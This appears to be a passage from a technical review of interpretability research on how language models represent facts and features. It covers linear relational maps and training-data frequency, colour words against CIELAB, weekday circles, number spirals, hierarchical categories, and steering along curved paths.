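In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that linear maps work best for facts whose subject and object often occur together in the training data. They used the map in reverse to find how to change a subject's hidden state so that the model would give a different answer, for example "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. They measured linearity by the share of these edits that worked. Across relations, this share had a correlation of 0.82 with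 how often the subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text, and 0.66 with the subject's own frequency.

On average, more than 90% of the edits worked once a relation's pairs had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, it made little difference whether the pairs reached this number early or late in training. Rare relations usually had no good linear map. For stars and their constellations, which occurred together only about 21 times on average, OLMo-7B answered 84% of the questions correctly, but only 44% of the edits worked. A model can therefore store a fact in a form that a single linear map cannot decode.

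The pattern also carries over between models. A formula fitted to OLMo's linear maps predicted word frequencies in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten 65% of the time. A formula that used only the model's confidence and accuracy was that close 42% of the time.

These results fit the statistical explanation, since a model can't learn accurate probability ratios from a few examples. But frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways, and Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, think the subject's vector may matter more than the pair's frequency. They took the middle-layer vector of a name in the neutral phrase "… is known for" and measured how strongly it already favored the answer, before the prompt mentioned the relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with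 how often the linear map matched the model's answer, compared with 0.46 for how often subject and object occurred together. The 0.46 isn't directly comparable with Merullo and colleagues' 0.82, which comes from different models and a different measure of linearity.

The table shows some of their relations. The last column gives the share of subjects for which the model mentioned the correct answer when it wrote freely about them.

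| Relation | Linear map matches the model | Answer mentioned unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| athlete and sport | 95% | 69% |
| city and country | 89% | 96% |
| country and capital | 88% | 29% |
| landmark and country | 80% | 56% |
| star and constellation | 47% | 48% |
| country and currency | 40% | 20% |
| person and father | 7% | 11% |

The match for capitals is based on fewer than ten countries. Scores can also be misleading because they count only the first token of an answer. For people and their universities, the map matched the model 59% of the time, but the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

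Rohweder and colleagues also used their neutral reading in place of the part of the linear map that depends on the subject. The map still gave the right sport for 21 of 24 athletes, down from 22, but the number of correct capitals fell from 12 to 7 out of 22. The neutral reading is therefore a better substitute for that part in some relations than in others.

The link with frequency is still only a correlation. Capitals are more frequent than the names of celebrities' fathers, but the model also predicts them more accurately, and there are fewer possible answers. Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics, but only for word vectors. A direct test would be to train two copies of a language model on texts that differ only in how often the pairs of one relation appear together, then compare how well a linear map works in each.

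## Features that need more than one direction

The theories of why training produces directions mostly deal with attributes that are present or absent, or that run from less to more. Colour fits neither pattern, because hues form a circle from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Each hue also varies in lightness and in saturation, or vividness. Blueness may therefore be a region of a space with several dimensions.

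Suppose two coordinates together represent hue and saturation, with grey at (0, 0) and a vivid blue at (1, 0). A vivid purple 60 degrees round the circle is at (0.5, 0.87), and a blue half as vivid is at (0.5, 0). Both have a projection of 0.5 onto the blue direction, so a component that reads only this direction can't distinguish them.

### Colour words and perceived colour

Colour scientists often use CIELAB, a space with one coordinate for lightness, one for red against green and one for yellow against blue. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look to people.

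Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether BERT and two similar models arrange colour words in the same way. They used a survey in which 51 people had each named 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common words. They took each word's vector from sentences such as "I have a red skirt".

The first method ranked pairs of color words by their similarity in the model and by their similarity in the color space CIELAB, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation in BERT's best layer was 0.24, so the rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The fixed word vectors of fastText, an older method, did almost as well, at 0.23.

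The second method fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB coordinates. Its score was the share of variation the map explained minus the share it explained after the colours were shuffled. BERT scored 0.76, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because each colour sample's vector was a weighted average of the vectors for the words people had used for it. All the samples were therefore mixtures of the same 18 vectors. A linear map can send 18 unrelated vectors to any 18 colours, so random vectors would probably have scored well too. Simple co-occurrence counts scored nearly as high as BERT, at 0.70 to 0.72.

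Warm colours such as red and yellow matched CIELAB better than cool ones such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this with a 2017 finding that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they talk about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) points out that green covers much more of colour space than yellow. Many different greens would then get nearly the same vector, and no map could separate them. This may be a simpler explanation for the linear map's results, but it doesn't explain why the rankings of word pairs also favoured warm colours on average.

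Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, later tested open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared distances between the models' representations of colour descriptions with distances between the colours in CIELAB, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With samples of 122 English descriptions, the five text-only models had highest scores of 0.20 to 0.26 and last-layer scores of 0.08 to 0.17. In three of them, the best match was in the token embeddings, before the first layer.

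Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for those without one, such as "dull teal". Shared words may account for part of this difference. Loyola and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a description, so "dark green" and "light green" would have similar vectors whatever the model had learned about colour.

A linear probe on layer 6 of Mistral-7B distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. A model can thus have a clear direction for warmth even if its colour space as a whole has a different shape from human colour space.

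### Days of the week on a circle

Weekdays are a simpler case than colours because they vary only in their place in the cycle. Number the days from Monday = 0 and put day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

"Two days later" then turns every point by two sevenths of a circle, or about 103 degrees. The table shows the vector one would have to add to get the same result.

| Day | Position | Two days later | Vector to add |
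|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | Wednesday (−0.22, 0.97) | (−1.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | Saturday (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.68, −1.41) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | Monday (1, 0) | (1.22, 0.97) |

Adding Monday's vector to Thursday gives (−2.12, 1.41), which is far outside the circle and still closer to Thursday than to any other day. No other arrangement of the days would help. Seven steps of one day lead back to the start, but adding the same non-zero vector seven times never does. A single matrix, on the other hand, works for every day:

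(x, y) → (−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y)

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular features in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examined the part of the hidden states that each group reconstructed. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around one circle and the months around another.

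A feature is irreducible if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude together are reducible because they vary more or less independently, and dog breeds are reducible because a dog usually has only one. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are often non-zero together, and knowing one of them leaves at most two possible values for the other.

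To see whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the word "Monday", they replaced the hidden state's position on the circle with the position of another day, and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions all over the circle's plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle around the circle.

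Later layers therefore take the day from the circle, but they may not calculate the answer by rotating it. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

### Calendar sums and number spirals

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates the answer differently. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

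They located the sum in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Copying the other way, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, made the model output 14 or, oddly, 114. A sum of 9 and a sum of 21 gave different numbers, although both correspond to September. They could reliably find the circle for the answer only from layers 22 to 25 onwards, after the sum had already appeared.

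The sum lies on other circles. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read the sine and cosine of 2πn/T from the hidden state for a sum n. The probes worked well for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point, so the angle gives the last digit. The circle for T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the addition, and switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

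A circle can't distinguish 14 from 24 by itself, but a spiral can. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers in two-digit sums as a spiral, according to Lee and colleagues. A simple version is

n → (n/10, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

In a spiral representation of numbers, the first coordinate increases steadily with the number, and the other two complete a circle each time the number increases by ten. Adding 6 moves every number 0.6 along the spiral's axis and turns it by 216 degrees, so the feature combines movement in a fixed direction with a rotation.

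### The gaps between the days

The circle of weekdays also has points between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B represents the days as seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

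They found the same shifts, but clock times moved a day's position on the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. They then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step in a direction outside the ring's plane, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours, so time of day has its own direction.

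When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most hidden states stayed close to the angle of one of the two days rather than between them, but were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. This suggests that the angle encodes which day it is and the distance from the centre encodes how certain the day is.

Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are themselves discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. There is some evidence that colour behaves differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) had a model name colours from web colour codes and moved its hidden states gradually along a curve from one colour to another. The names changed smoothly as the hidden states moved.

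### Categories inside categories

Navy is a kind of blue, and blue is a kind of colour. If each had an unrelated direction, a component that looks for blue things would miss navy ones. One solution is for each narrower category to add something to the broader one:

- colour = (1, 0, 0)
- blue = (1, 1, 0)
- navy = (1, 1, 1)

The step from "colour" to "blue" is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "colour", and the step from "blue" to "navy" is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to "blue". Replacing the blue part with a red part then leaves the amount of "colour" unchanged.

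In 2025, Park and others extended their work on the causal inner product to such categories and reported this pattern in a model's output vectors. For example, the difference between "mammal" and "animal" was nearly perpendicular to "animal". Lee and colleagues consider the comparison with random vectors uninformative. If r is a random vector that stands in for "animal", then

(mammal − r) · r = mammal · r − ‖r‖² ≈ −‖r‖²

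because unrelated vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The random version is bound to fail the test, so beating it proves little.

Park's results are again limited to single tokens and the last step of the model. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied middle layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from members to categories, such as from cities to countries. They inverted the map to get a direction for each category, then assigned each member to the category whose direction had the largest dot product with the member's representation. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

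In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right category for 52% of research topics, 68% of places and 93% of organisations. Subtracting one category's direction and adding another's made the model prefer the new category in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. After this change, the model classified Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but it still classified LeBron James as a basketball player. These scores count only facts that the model already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

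Some errors suggest the levels are partly separate. The method placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but also, correctly, in Eastern Asia. It correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean, but then also as a fish.

A hierarchy takes many dimensions to represent. Sakata and colleagues got the best results with 150 to 250 out of several thousand. The dimensions differed between domains such as people and places, but the categories were arranged similarly within them. The study covered five domains but not colour, so it remains to be tested whether models represent navy as blue plus something else.

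### Whether a circle refutes the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues give the weekday circle as one of their counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. They accept that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane within the hidden states. They credit this distinction to a discussion that followed an earlier version of their paper, and cite Olah among others. Olah mainly requires that features add and scale.

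The weekdays meet that standard fairly well. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token pieces of web text that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. The preceding text moved all seven days by roughly the same vector and kept their arrangement, as expected if the day and the context add. Uncertain days lie closer to the centre, which looks like scaling.

Single directions are still useful when the days of the week lie on a circle. The projection onto Wednesday's direction is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other days, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 would pick out only Wednesday. However, no single direction represents the relation "two days later".

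Single directions alone can even describe a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The counts lie on a curve, but ten dictionary entries, with two or three active at a time, closely approximate 150 points on it. Peng and colleagues similarly rebuilt curves for colours and dates from small sets of entries. They stress that these shapes come from which entries are active together, not from similarity between the entries' directions.

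Engels and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder would tend to break up a circle whether or not the model treats its parts separately. A dictionary could describe the circle with two directions, but almost every point would need both. The penalty on active entries favours many directions around the circle, each used for a small stretch. Finding separate entries is therefore not enough to conclude that they are the real features.

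Concentric codes are a harder case for both views. In 2024, Csordás and others found that GRUs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time, use such codes for a token's position. In a concentric code, position determines the size of a vector instead of its direction. Suppose a network stores two letters as one number, with A as 1 and B as −1, and shrinks the second letter to a tenth:

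| Letters | Stored number |
|---|---|
| AA | 1.1 |
| AB | 0.9 |
| BA | −0.9 |
| BB | −1.1 |

The sign gives the first letter. The second letter alternates down the column, so no threshold separates A from B, and a network has to identify the first letter and subtract its contribution before it can decode the second. The stored number is still a sum, but a smaller amount now means that the letter came later, not that a feature is weaker. This also contradicts Olah's version of the hypothesis, at least for GRUs. Most of the other non-linear cases from language models in Lee and colleagues' list are circles and spirals, which do lie in flat subspaces.

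### Rotations and curved paths

If some features are curved, adding a straight vector may be a poor way to change them. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, use rotations to predict how the embedding of a sentence changes when someone negates it, makes it conditional or makes it more polite. The embeddings they study all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, and adding a vector generally moves them off it. The method has three steps:

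1. Rotate each original sentence to the same reference point, and apply the same rotation to its changed version.
2. Average the directions and distances from the reference point to the changed versions.
3. For a new sentence, rotate this average back to where the sentence lies and follow it along the surface of the sphere.

Across seven languages and three embedding models, the predictions for negated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.788 with the true embeddings. That figure alone doesn't show that the rotation helped, because "the door is open" and "the door is not open" probably already have similar embeddings. For small changes, the averaging in the second step also gives nearly the same result as ordinary averaging followed by rescaling. Freenor and Alvarez see their results as support for the linear representation hypothesis, with arcs in place of straight lines.

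Curved paths have a clearer measured advantage inside language models. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average hidden state for each answer to questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

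On the weekday circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where no day is strongly represented. Steering along this line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The table shows how far, over the whole path, the outputs strayed from the model's unsteered outputs.

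| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve was 2.8 times better on average. However, both paths end at the same hidden state, so the curve has no advantage for simply changing Monday to Thursday. It helps when stopping partway, for example to make a colour slightly greener without making it greyer.

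The smooth change also depends on which layer one steers. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the hidden state in layer 28 of 32, where few layers remain to process it. When Gupta and colleagues used the same prompts but moved the weekday along its ring in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and then switched quickly to the next.
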